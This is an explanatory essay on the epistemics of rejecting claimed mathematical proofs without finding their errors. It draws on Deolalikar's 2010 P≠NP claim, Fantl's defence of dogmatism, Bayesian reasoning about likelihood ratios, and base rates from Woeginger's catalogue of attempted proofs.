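# When it is rational to reject a claimed proof without finding its error

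## Claimed proofs and the ways to reject them

Famous open problems in mathematics attract many more announced solutions than correct ones. The few people who could judge these announcements have other work to do, and they reject most of them, often without saying which step is wrong. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (January 2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how someone who is sent a complicated solution to a famous, decades-old problem can decide, in ten minutes or less, whether it is worth reading.

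A preprint presented what its author claimed was a fast method that always solves graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Aaronson told people who asked him about it that he had not read it, that reading all such papers would leave him no time for anything else, and that this one somehow fell short of his threshold of plausibility. Three commenters wrote that the paper looked good. Then a bug came to light and the author withdrew the claim. Aaronson could have ended up as the reactionary who missed a new Ramanujan (the self-taught Indian mathematician whom other professors had passed over before G. H. Hardy read his letter), or he could have spent his life proofreading the work of cranks. He responded to this problem with a list of warning signs that a reader can look for without following the argument.

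A claimed proof is a manuscript that is offered as a proof and that experts have so far neither accepted nor refuted. A located error is a specific step that someone has shown to be false or not to follow. An undiagnosed rejection is the rejection of a claimed proof without a located error.

### How a proof fails

A proof starts from statements that everyone grants and moves by steps, each of which has to follow from what stands before it, until it reaches the theorem. There is no allowance for a step that mostly works. An old schoolroom trick makes the point. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero. Then:

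- a² = ab
- a² − b² = ab − b²
- (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
- a + b = b
- 2b = b, and therefore 2 = 1

Every line is justified except the fourth, which comes from dividing both sides by a − b, that is, by zero. Everything after the fourth line depends on it, so the valid lines can't make up for the error. In a research paper the steps branch, so an error in a side remark may do no harm, but an error in a step that the main result depends on leaves that result unproved. The result may still be true, since people have also reached true statements by bad arguments.

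A flaw in a proof is a repairable gap if a replacement exists for the bad step and the rest of the argument can stay as it is. If nobody can see a replacement without ideas that the manuscript does not contain, the flaw is a fatal error. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but it had a flaw that he and Richard Taylor did not fix until September 1994. Until they fixed it, nobody knew which kind of flaw it was.

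### P versus NP and the claim of 2010

Much of the public argument about how to treat claimed proofs has concerned one problem, P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. MIT News illustrated the difference with a party host who wants a guest list that satisfies certain conditions about who comes and who stays away. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition makes three demands, each about one guest, and at least one of them must be met. Checking a finished list is easy, but finding one may be very hard. A hundred possible guests allow about 10³⁰ lists, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and P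 versus NP is the question of whether such methods exist.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method solves 3-SAT. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof either way. The problem is easy to get wrong because close relatives of 3-SAT do have fast methods. Two examples are 2-SAT, in which each condition involves two variables instead of three, and a variant called XOR-SAT. A correct proof that 3-SAT is hard must therefore fail when applied to either of them.

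The P versus NP question was still publicly open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished results. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) noted that this result does not imply P ≠ NP.

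In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a manuscript claiming to prove P ≠ NP. He was a respected researcher and the paper was competent, but experts publicly exposed its faults within about a week. *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*, by Richard Lipton with Ken Regan (2010), sets out the two main ones. Deolalikar had described P in formal logic, using a theorem of Neil Immerman's. Immerman pointed out that Deolalikar had misapplied the theorem and that the class he had described was smaller than P, so anything he proved about that class was not a result about P.

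The second fault concerned the idea that the solutions of an easy problem have a compact description while those of a hard one do not. Terence Tao, one of the leading mathematicians in the discussion, found that the manuscript confused two senses of "compact". Easy problems have the property in the looser sense, but Deolalikar's argument at best suggested that hard problems lack it in the stricter sense, so it did not establish a difference between the two.

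Lipton and Regan thought Immerman's objection was potentially fatal. Tao came to regard it, in hindsight, as somewhat secondary to the confusion over compactness, because Deolalikar could drop that part of the argument and try another. Tao compared the manuscript to the blueprint of a car that gets 200 miles to the gallon. Immerman's objection was like finding bad wiring in the engine, which the inventor then offers to replace with a simpler one. The confusion over compactness was like finding that the fuel line goes to some other part of the car instead of the engine.

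A few days earlier, Tao had also split the question "is the proof correct?" into three, which Lipton (2010) reprinted in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*. Tao asked whether the proof works after minor changes, whether it works after major ones, and whether the general strategy has any hope of succeeding. His answers at the time were no to the first, probably not without substantial new ideas to the second, and not yet resolved for the third. The third question can stay open even when a particular manuscript cannot be repaired.

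### Four things that rejecting can mean

People rejected Deolalikar's proof in different ways before anyone had located these faults. To "reject" a claimed proof may mean declining to read it, withholding acceptance, judging the proof wrong, or judging the theorem false.

Of the ways to reject a claimed proof, declining to read it needs the least justification. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, Aaronson explained that he had not had a chance to study the 103 pages and would not interrupt his vacation to do so unless experts who had studied them told him he should. That decision alone does not commit him to any view about the proof. In *On Resolving the P vs NP Problem*, Oded Goldreich refuses as a rule to check claims to have settled famous problems, and advises other experts to refuse, unless the author indicates clearly and convincingly how the work succeeds where many others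 failed. He thinks an outsider is very unlikely to succeed, but expects that one who did would have an insight striking enough to win readers anyway. One can also leave a proof unread while believing it. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought OpenAI's 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was technically correct, but had so far learned very little from it.

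To withhold acceptance is to judge that there is not yet enough evidence to treat the theorem as proved and build on it. In the first days of Deolalikar's manuscript, it was enough that the experts had not finished checking it. That is a modest ground, but it takes more than the vacationer needs, since one has to know how the checking stands. *Warning* (Goldreich, 2021) is an unusually pure example from another case. Goldreich edits an online repository of reports in complexity theory, and he told readers that one report with very large claims had not met the repository's usual reasonable level of confidence. He added that the claims, as written, were extremely hard to verify or refute, but he did not call any of them false.

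Aaronson did more than withhold acceptance of Deolalikar's proof. He announced that if it won the Clay prize he would add $200,000, which he could not comfortably afford. He said that he had not pinpointed the flaw, but that long experience with competent but unsuccessful attempts let him foresee how this one would end. Someone who thinks the chances are even can withhold acceptance, but judging the proof wrong requires reasons to think an error likely. Aaronson had such reasons, and he was right, though anybody who had bet against every earlier claimed proof of P ≠ NP would have been right as well. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2010), in *P ≠ NP*, also bet against the proof on 9 August, noting that there were no independent verifications or refutations yet. He added on 16 August that the proof seemed seriously flawed, and on 11 September that it was wrong. His verdict hardly changed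 over that month, but by the end it rested on completely different grounds.

Aaronson rejected claimed proofs of P ≠ NP while believing that P ≠ NP is true, as he told a reader in the comments to *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, he explained that he had bet against one attempt, though he hoped to see statements of that kind proved in his lifetime. To judge the theorem false, he would have needed evidence against the statement itself, such as a fast method for 3-SAT.

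If a theorem is false, every claimed proof of it is wrong, so the chance that the theorem is false can never exceed the chance that the proof is wrong. It can be much smaller. Someone can consistently give Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP a 99 percent chance of being wrong and the theorem itself only a 3 percent chance of being false. Doubt about a theorem can also be the reason for rejecting its proof. Most experts already think P = NP is false, for reasons unrelated to any particular manuscript, and conclude that a claimed proof of it must be wrong.

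### Unrefuted by whom?

People whose manuscripts are rejected sometimes point out that nobody has found a mistake. How much this supports the proof depends on who has looked for one. Lipton (2019), in *Why Check A Proof*, observed that if there is no reason to check a proof then nobody will check it, and called this almost a tautology. Gerhard Woeginger's catalogue of attempts, *The P-versus-NP page*, includes both claims with a known error and claims with no recorded response. Sergey Gubin's claim of October 2006 that P = NP drew a full refutation in April 2008. Ari Blinder, who claimed the opposite in December 2009, announced the following March that he had found a hole in his own proof. But the catalogue lists no reply to an algorithm of January 2005 that would also have given P = NP. It names no error in that algorithm, but this may be because nobody read past the abstract.

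Some readers look for the error and give up. In *Debunking Proofs* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a reader recalls that as a graduate student he went through claimed proofs until he either found the mistake or could no longer understand them. The second happened more often. A reader who stops because he can no longer follow the argument has found no error, but he would not have found one in the rest of the paper either. The three commenters who liked the graph isomorphism preprint may have been in a similar position, since their approval did not mean that they would have noticed the bug.

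Computers can now do part of the checking. Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture came with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted the company's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The program had checked the logic of the encoded statements, but a person still has to examine whether those statements match what the paper claims.

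### Putting numbers on it

All this can be made more exact with odds. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99: one chance that the proof is correct against ninety-nine that it is wrong. The odds before some new piece of evidence are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. The link between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the proof is correct than if it is wrong:

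posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claimed proof has a 1 percent chance of being correct, or prior odds of 1 to 99 (the figures here are invented). Experts study it for a month and report no error. If they never raise false alarms, they were certain to report no error in a correct proof. Suppose they would miss the error in a wrong proof one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, and the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. The month of scrutiny has made the proof about nine times as likely to be correct, but it is still probably wrong. If nobody had read the proof, no error would have been reported whether it was correct or not. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the probability would stay at 1 percent however many years passed.

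People sometimes commit themselves to numbers like these. One commenter tried to work out Aaronson's from his offer of $200,000, reasoning that if getting his message across was worth $100 to him, he should have made the offer only if he put the chance of paying at about 0.05 percent or less. Aaronson replied that he would surely agree if he were a Bayesian rationalist, so he did not quite adopt the figure as his own. Another commenter gave Deolalikar a 10 percent chance of claiming the prize.

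By contrast, in November 2026 the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 to 99 percent confident in a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before anyone had independently verified it. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), the proof consisted of Lean code, and Maynard's caution was about whether the code proves the intended hypothesis. Deolalikar's proof was 103 pages of prose, and any step could have contained an error.

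In AI debate, a proposed method of supervision, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge may face an argument that is too long to check and contains a bad step neither debater can find. The judge would still have to decide whether to accept it, as Aaronson did with the claimed proofs in his inbox.

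## Whether a rejection must name the error

Anyone who judges a claimed proof wrong must think that at least one of its steps fails, but they can have good reason to think so without knowing which one. People whose manuscripts are rejected often demand that the critic identify the bad step. The demand sounds fair, because mathematicians write proofs down so that others can object to a particular line. Philosophers have argued about how far it is reasonable to reject an argument without locating its error, mostly with politics, religion and science in mind.

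In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" to a person if they have spent significant time with it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He calls an argument misleading if its conclusion is false. Fantl thinks people can often know that an apparently flawless argument is misleading simply because they know its conclusion is false.

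### Fantl's dogmatism and the case against it

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fantl defines you as open-minded toward an argument if and only if you meet three conditions. Your feelings do not set you against it, you have no tendency to break the rules of discussion unreasonably when you respond to it, and you are willing to let it persuade you significantly if you spend significant time on it, find the steps compelling and can't locate a flaw. By this definition, a mathematician who patiently works through a claimed proof of P = NP is closed-minded if he has decided that he won't move toward believing it even if he finds nothing wrong.

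The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggested that an open mind might require only a willingness to keep thinking. Fantl replied with the example of a scholar who spends his life thinking about Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but never worries that they might be right. It would be odd to call him open-minded about them.

Fantl defends what he calls forward-looking dogmatism, the view that you can know something, refuse to let an apparently flawless argument against it lower your confidence, and go on knowing it. Hardly anyone would deny that a pupil who can't find the division by zero in the proof that 2 = 1 still knows that 2 is not 1. Fantl thinks the same is true of some controversial beliefs, because for many things we know, a clever person could build a misleading counterargument that we couldn't fault. We should therefore expect to meet such arguments occasionally, and meeting one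 is only weak evidence that we were wrong.

The opposing view is that an argument which survives an honest search for errors should make the searcher less confident in their own belief. Fantl quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought we may presume an opinion true when people have had every opportunity to contest it and have not refuted it. Probability gives this view a firmer basis. If finding a flaw would have made you surer of your belief, then failing to find one must make you less sure, because a fair test can't only come out in your favour.

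Suppose that you are 99 percent sure of a claim, and that you give an argument against it the remaining 1 percent chance of being sound. Suppose also that you would find a flaw in a bad argument half the time. If you look and find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, and the chance that the argument is sound rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Fantl's dogmatist refuses to make even this small change. But someone who is still 98 percent sure can reasonably go on rejecting the argument. The opposing view shows that he has to lower his confidence, but not that he has to either name the error or give in.

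### Kripke's paradox

Fantl's reason for not revising a belief at all is close to the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke devised and Gilbert Harman discussed in print in 1973. Suppose you know that some claim is true. Then any evidence against the claim is misleading, because it points toward something false. You can work this out before you see any of the evidence, and you ought to disregard evidence that you know is misleading. It seems to follow that once you know something, you ought to disregard whatever anyone later brings against it.

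Harman's solution was that people can lose knowledge. While you know a claim is true, you may also know that any evidence against it would be misleading. But when you get such evidence, it may be strong enough that you no longer know the claim, and then you no longer know that the evidence is misleading.

Fantl accepts the uncomfortable conclusion for cases in which the knowledge survives. He reasons that if you know a glass contains petrol, you should not drink from it, and likewise that if you know an argument is misleading, you should not let it change your mind. He agrees that knowledge doesn't always survive. For example, someone who hears many historians testify on television that Washington was not the first American president stops knowing that he was.

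The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought this example exposed a deeper problem. Before the programme, the viewer knew that Washington was the first president, so by Fantl's principle he should have changed the channel. The reviewer called this "ostrich epistemology", in which you get knowledge and then hide. Fantl's general answer to worries about abuse is that people can misapply a true rule. For example, it is safe to fire an empty gun, even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill somebody. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't help people tell whether they have the knowledge the rule requires.

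Mathematicians often lack the knowledge that Fantl's principle requires. A mathematician knows that 2 is not 1, so he knows that the schoolroom proof that 2 = 1 contains an error. But he doesn't know that P ≠ NP in the same sense, because it has no accepted proof. Even if he is 97 percent sure of it, he can't use Fantl's principle to disregard a claimed proof that P = NP, so he has to go back to weighing probabilities.

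### What the reader owes the author

A reader may be justified in rejecting an argument and still owe its author a search for the error. Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees with Fantl that we rarely have to engage open-mindedly with a claim we know is false, but she objects to his argument that we often shouldn't engage with a closed mind either. He thinks that you put the other person off if you announce that nothing will change your mind, and deceive them if you hide it.

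McCormick's example is a friend who loses his job, spends months at home on social media and begins to repeat the QAnon conspiracy theory. You can try to understand how he came to believe it, and hope he gives it up, without being willing to believe it yourself. She thinks that keeping part of your attitude to yourself need not be deceptive. We do much the same with a person whose fear or anger is misplaced, since telling him at once that he is wrong to feel it seldom helps. Fantl replied that this approach is probably possible but hard to sustain. The friend wants a point-by-point answer and will see anything less as evasion.

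With proofs the difficulty is smaller. A referee can openly tell an author that he is sure the proof is wrong and intends to find out where. If he finds the bad step, the author can check it, and it no longer matters that the referee was sure beforehand. If he finds nothing, he is in the position Fantl describes, with a firm opinion but no answer that would satisfy the author. He may have good grounds for his opinion, but he hasn't told the author what to repair.

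### Whether a novice is better placed than an expert

Fantl also argues that lacking expertise can protect knowledge. If you can't evaluate a certain kind of argument, it isn't surprising when a bad one seems flawless to you, so failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Take again an argument with a 1 percent chance of being sound. For a novice who would miss the flaw in a bad argument 95 times in 100, finding no flaw gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so the chance stays very close to 1 percent. For an expert who would miss it only 10 times in 100, the chance rises to about 9 percent.

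A novice can rationally reject an argument without finding its error only if his own belief rests on something he can judge better than he can judge the argument. Fantl applies this to psychic phenomena, whose defenders offer statistical analyses of many controlled experiments. A person with no training in statistics may be unable to fault these analyses, but Fantl thinks he can still know that psychic powers do not exist, because this is obvious to him. Fantl allows that a feeling of obviousness may draw on a lifetime of ordinary experience.

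Ballantyne doubted that an amateur should trust this feeling on a specialised subject, since it has not been trained on a representative sample of the evidence. He also imagined an amateur who realises that he would have to change his mind, at least a little, if he had done the work of becoming an expert and still found no flaw. Ballantyne asked why laziness should entitle this amateur to keep his view. Fantl replied that the amateur can instead reason that he should expect the argument to look worrying, since he doesn't really understand it, and that an expert could presumably find what is wrong with it.

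That reply makes the amateur depend on what experts would find, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought the amateur had been depending on experts all along. The logician Graham Priest has an argument against the law of non-contradiction, which holds that a statement and its denial can't both be true. The reviewer may be unable to fault the argument, but he can rely on his good reason to think that most expert logicians do not consider it flawless. He thinks that if he knew nothing about their opinions, he would no longer know that the law is true. He added that an amateur who is easily fooled by arguments against his view of the climate may have been just as easily fooled by the arguments for it.

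In the reviewer's hardest case for Fantl, a novice and an expert both know something, then meet an argument against it that neither can fault. On Fantl's view, the expert's failure is more surprising, so she may lose her knowledge while the novice keeps his, even if he watches her change her mind. The reviewer found this absurd. Fantl concedes much of the point. He told Ballantyne that an amateur who learns that the expert couldn't expose a flaw may lose his own knowledge too. A novice's inexperience therefore protects his knowledge only from his own failure to find a flaw. An outsider who couldn't find the error in Deolalikar's manuscript learned almost nothing about it from that, but he still had good reason to care what Immerman and Tao found.

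### When being convinced is no evidence

Scott Alexander reached a similar position without assuming he knew the truth beforehand. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb, then read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and so on for several more rounds.

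Reading other crackpots changed Alexander's mind. They all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood can't have been a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Since at least some of the theories had to be false and he had found all of them practically proven, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what archaeology professors believed.

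If false arguments in some field convince you as often as true ones do, then being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep your prior odds. Alexander only has to know that he is a poor judge of a certain kind of argument, which he had evidence of, whereas Fantl's dogmatist has to know that the conclusion is false. Woeginger's catalogue offers a similar test because it lists claimed proofs of both P = NP and P ≠ NP. A reader who finds one of each equally convincing has learned that his conviction is little evidence that such a proof is correct.

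Alexander goes too far when he says that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the crackpot is right. By his own reasoning, the probability stays where it was, which was presumably above zero. It would stay at 50% if the question had started out evenly balanced.

The argument does not apply to a reader who can tell good arguments from bad ones, even imperfectly. Suppose a complexity theorist is convinced by nine in ten correct proofs and three in ten wrong ones. When a proof convinces him, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so he would be discarding evidence if he ignored his reaction. Alexander trusts his own reason in most cases, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never develop his kind of helplessness, because only they can find out that something basic is wrong.

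Fewer readers are probably helpless when assessing a proof than when assessing a claim about ancient history, because a patient student can check a line of algebra without having read the literature. But it is harder to notice that the author has misapplied a theorem or used a word in two senses, as Deolalikar did. A student may be able to check every calculation on a page and still be a poor judge of the argument they are supposed to support.

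### The limit set by the conclusion

A reader can't reasonably be more confident in a claimed proof than in the theorem it is meant to prove. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses the general pattern of reasoning. One person accepts A, and that A implies B, and concludes that B is true. Another is certain that B is false and concludes that A must be false. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world in this way, because he was surer that he had a hand than he was of their premises. In a claimed proof of P = NP, the premises are usually axioms and known theorems that nobody wants to give up, so a reader who rejects the conclusion has to suppose that some step doesn't follow.

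Since a false theorem has no valid proof, the size of the limit comes from a line of arithmetic:

chance that the proof is valid = chance that the theorem is true × chance that the proof is valid if the theorem is true

A proof can be valid only if its conclusion is true, so it can't be more likely to be valid than its conclusion is to be true. Suppose a reader has seen only the title of a manuscript that claims to prove P = NP, and he gives P = NP a 3 percent chance of being true (the figures here are assumptions chosen for the example). He should then give the proof at most a 3 percent chance of being valid. If he also thinks that a manuscript like this one would have only a 10 percent chance of being valid even if P = NP were true, the result is 0.3 percent.

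Now suppose that the manuscript claims P ≠ NP instead, which the reader thinks is 97 percent likely to be true. If he again gives the proof a 10 percent chance of being valid assuming the statement is true, its overall chance of being valid is 9.7 percent, about thirty-two times that of the proof of P = NP. The overall chance still can't exceed the statement's chance of being true, but a limit of 97 percent hardly restricts it. To bring the overall chance down to about 1 percent, the reader must lower the 10 percent to about 1 percent, and for that he needs reasons to distrust this particular proof, not just an opinion about P versus NP.

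A reason to reject a proof doesn't have to identify the error. For example, if a method for proving P ≠ NP would also prove 2-SAT hard, it must contain an error somewhere, because 2-SAT is known to be easy. This is a reason to reject the proof but not to doubt P ≠ NP. Fantl's argument doesn't cover this case. His dogmatist rejects an argument because he knows its conclusion is false, whereas Aaronson rejected proofs whose conclusion he believed.

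The Riemann hypothesis is like P ≠ NP in this respect. Number theorists mostly believed it long before the claimed proof of November 2026, so they had little reason to doubt the proof on the grounds that the hypothesis was false. Maynard's remaining doubt was about what the Lean code proved. An error in a proof is generally weak evidence that the theorem is false. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks and ability to defend* collects anecdotes about such errors and suggests that they tended to affect the proofs and not the results.

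The 3 percent limit on a proof of P = NP should change with new evidence. Suppose experts check the proof so thoroughly that they would certainly pass a correct proof and would pass a wrong one only one time in a thousand. If they pass it, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the chance that the proof is valid rises from 0.3 percent to about 75 percent. The chance that P = NP, which is still the upper limit, rises from 3 percent to about 76 percent, including a small chance that the theorem is true although this proof is wrong. A reader who keeps the limit at 3 percent behaves like the dogmatist in Kripke's paradox. No proof could persuade a reader who gave P = NP a chance of exactly zero, and *One Man’s Modus Ponens* warns that this way of rejecting arguments can become a license for fanaticism.

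### Errors that nobody could find

In a passage quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means showing that a premise is false or that a step doesn't follow. When two seemingly airtight arguments contradict each other, at least one of them contains an error, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Drescher thinks that adding more counterarguments can't resolve such a paradox, and that somebody has to find the error.

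Topologists met a contradiction of this kind in the early 1970s over γ₁, an element of the stable homotopy groups of spheres. The elements of these groups represent ways of mapping a sphere onto another of lower dimension, and two maps count as the same if one can be continuously deformed into the other. An element is zero if its map can be shrunk to a point. Zahler was studying the family that includes γ₁ in *Existence of the stable homotopy family {γ_t}* (1973), and he and Emery Thomas found that γ₁ was not zero. Shichirô Oka and Hirosi Toda claimed to have proved that it was zero.

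J. F. Adams took up the question in an addendum to his spring 1973 course in Chicago, included in Adams and Fiedorowicz (2010), *Localisation and Completion*. He used γ₁ to glue a higher-dimensional cell to a sphere. If γ₁ were zero, the resulting space would be, up to deformation, two spheres joined at a point, and a certain algebraic operation on it would give zero. Adams calculated the operation and got a nonzero result, which supported Thomas and Zahler. In Drescher's terms, this countered Oka and Toda without invalidating their proof, because the calculation didn't identify a bad step in it.

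This was very probably the dispute that Gina Kolata described in *Science* in 1976 and that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis retold in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979; reprinted in Tymoczko 1986). In their telling, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results by long calculations and exchanged proofs. Each group had every motive to find the other's mistake, but neither could. Then a third group obtained a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to think further. The dispute may have been resolved before the story became famous, since a June 1976 *Science News* headline, *Math 'Conflict' Long Resolved*, probably refers to it.

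A third proof can do more than Drescher's remark suggests. Suppose that each proof, taken alone, has a 90 percent chance of being correct, and that errors in different proofs are independent. If two proofs contradict each other, the chance that each is correct falls to about 47 percent. If a third proof then supports the first, the chance that the second is correct falls to about 8 percent. The second proof is then probably wrong, even though nobody has located an error in it. This reasoning depends heavily on independence, since two proofs that rely on the same mistaken lemma count as little more than one.

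The notes from Adams's course also contain the opposite case, a located gap in a proof of something true. In the main part of the course he tried to construct a large class of localisations, which let topologists study a space one prime number at a time. During the lectures he found that he couldn't show that certain collections were small enough to count as sets, and this apparent flaw kept the notes from formal publication. A. K. Bousfield later proved by other methods that the localisations exist. Zig Fiedorowicz, who had taken the notes as a graduate student, had long thought the gap was easy to mend, and he eventually added an epilogue that mended it.

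Vladimir Voevodsky's experience shows what can happen when two arguments contradict each other and no third one decides between them. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem implying that certain algebraic structures could represent every space, as far as homotopy theory is concerned. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that this was false because the structures couldn't represent even the ordinary two-dimensional sphere, but he didn't show where the proof went wrong.

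Voevodsky described the aftermath in a 2014 lecture, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. Simpson hadn't identified the mistake, so it was unclear whether the original paper or the counterexample was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it didn't apply. Both had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians became doubtful enough to stop using the theorem, but nobody pressed either man to settle the matter, and Voevodsky remained sure they were right until autumn 2013.

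## How often claimed proofs turn out to be correct

The calculations so far have mostly started from invented figures, such as a 1 percent chance that a claimed proof is correct. A reader can get a better figure by working out what share of earlier claims of the same kind were correct. That share is the base rate, and the set of earlier claims is the reference class.

Choosing a reference class is harder than calculating its base rate, because every manuscript belongs to several classes. Deolalikar's manuscript was about P versus NP, came from a researcher who knew the field, and had not yet been reviewed by a journal. There is no reason to expect the same base rate in all three classes. Cases in a narrow class resemble the manuscript more closely, but there may be only a handful of them.

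### The claims about P versus NP

Woeginger's list, *The P-versus-NP page*, is the nearest thing to a census of claimed proofs for a single problem, and it had 116 entries when he last revised it in September 2016. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020) gives Ken Regan's count of the entries by conclusion: 62 for P = NP, 49 for P ≠ NP, 3 for the question being unprovable or undecidable, 1 for both answers, and 1 that claims nothing.

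We can tell without reading them that at least 49 of these proofs must be wrong, because the 49 proofs that P ≠ NP all fail if P = NP, and the 62 proofs that P = NP all fail otherwise. The entry for both answers is wrong either way. Logic alone still allows about half the list to be correct, so the rest of the case against it has to come from experts.

Experts have accepted only one paper mentioned on Woeginger's list, and it doesn't settle P versus NP. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart claimed to prove P = NP by rewriting a hard routing problem as a linear program, a type of problem for which fast methods exist. Mihalis Yannakakis then proved that symmetric linear programs of the kind Swart used would have to be exponentially large. Woeginger cites Yannakakis's paper under Swart's entry as the response to it. Experts have therefore accepted none of the 116 claims to settle P versus NP.

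Taken literally, this gives a base rate of zero, which no later evidence could raise. Laplace's rule avoids the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) / (116 + 2) = 1/118 ≈ 0.85 percent

This estimate is right for someone who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, a generous assumption for a famous open problem. Some statisticians instead add half a success and half a failure to the counts, which lowers the estimate to about 0.43 percent. The 116 failures show that the rate is low, but not which of these two figures is more accurate.

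A run of 116 failed proofs can put an upper limit on how often such claims are correct. If each claim had an independent chance p of being correct, the chance of 116 failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹¹⁶, which is less than 5 percent for any p above about 2.5 percent. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives nearly the same limit, 2.6 percent.

### Who gets onto the list

These figures treat the 116 entries as independent trials, but they aren't quite independent because several authors appear more than once. One of them claimed P ≠ NP in 2012, P = NP in 2015 and P ≠ NP again in 2016. If the list is equivalent to only 80 independent claims (a guess, to show the effect), Laplace's estimate rises to 1.2 percent and the upper limit to a little under 4 percent.

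The entries are not a random sample either. Woeginger asked readers to send him links, and many entries thank someone for one, so a claim was more likely to appear if someone had noticed it and thought it worth passing on. He could not list proofs that people mailed privately to professors or that authors dropped after a colleague found the mistake. The list also stops in 2016, but people kept claiming proofs. For example, the first comment under Lipton's 2020 post links to what the commenter calls the answer. Nearly all the missing proofs are presumably wrong, so a complete list would probably have an even lower success rate.

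The people on Woeginger's list don't seem typical of complexity theorists. Regan mentions polls by William Gasarch that found about 80 percent support for P ≠ NP, and more among those who had worked on the problem longer. Yet most of the claims on the list are that P = NP. Regan suggests this may be because it seems easier to imagine finding a single fast algorithm than ruling out all of them. But the imbalance also suggests that many of the authors came from outside the community Gasarch polled. If so, the base rate from this list fits an unknown author better than Deolalikar.

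Using an open problem adds a further bias, because the list of attempts could not have contained a success. A list of attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem drawn up in 1992 would also have contained only failures, two years before Wiles and Taylor repaired the proof. The effect of this bias is limited, though. If the next claim about P versus NP were correct, the record would become 1 out of 117, and Laplace's rule would give 2/119, or 1.7 percent, which is double the current estimate but still very low.

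In 2020, Regan thought P versus NP had been open too long for data on how long other conjectures took to settle to help predict when it would be settled. The problem was then almost fifty years old, counting from Stephen Cook's paper.

### Strangers, specialists and journals

*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), a post on the Experimental Mathematics blog, starts from the presumption that a claimed proof of a big result from an unlikely source has, before anyone has read it, at best a 5 percent chance of holding up. This figure is a judgement and is not based on a count of cases. The post followed Gerhard Opfer's announcement of a proof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

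If each claim about P versus NP independently had a 5 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 116 on Woeginger's list would fail would be about 0.3 percent. By this rough check, 5 percent is too high for that problem. It may still be reasonable for big results in general. Not every well-known problem is as hard as P versus NP, and the same post recalls that a genuine breakthrough, the fast test for prime numbers that three researchers in Kanpur found in August 2002, first became known through an online announcement.

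Although both figures are small, the difference between them affects how much evidence a reader needs before he should think a proof as likely right as wrong. If he starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, but if he starts at 0.85 percent, he needs a ratio of 117. Approval from experts who never reject a correct proof and miss a real error one time in fifty has a ratio of 50, which is enough to bring the first reader past even odds but not the second.

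Whichever figure he picks, he shouldn't count the same fact twice. The 5 percent already allows for the author's obscurity, because he considered that when choosing the class, so he shouldn't mark the proof down further for having an author he has never heard of.

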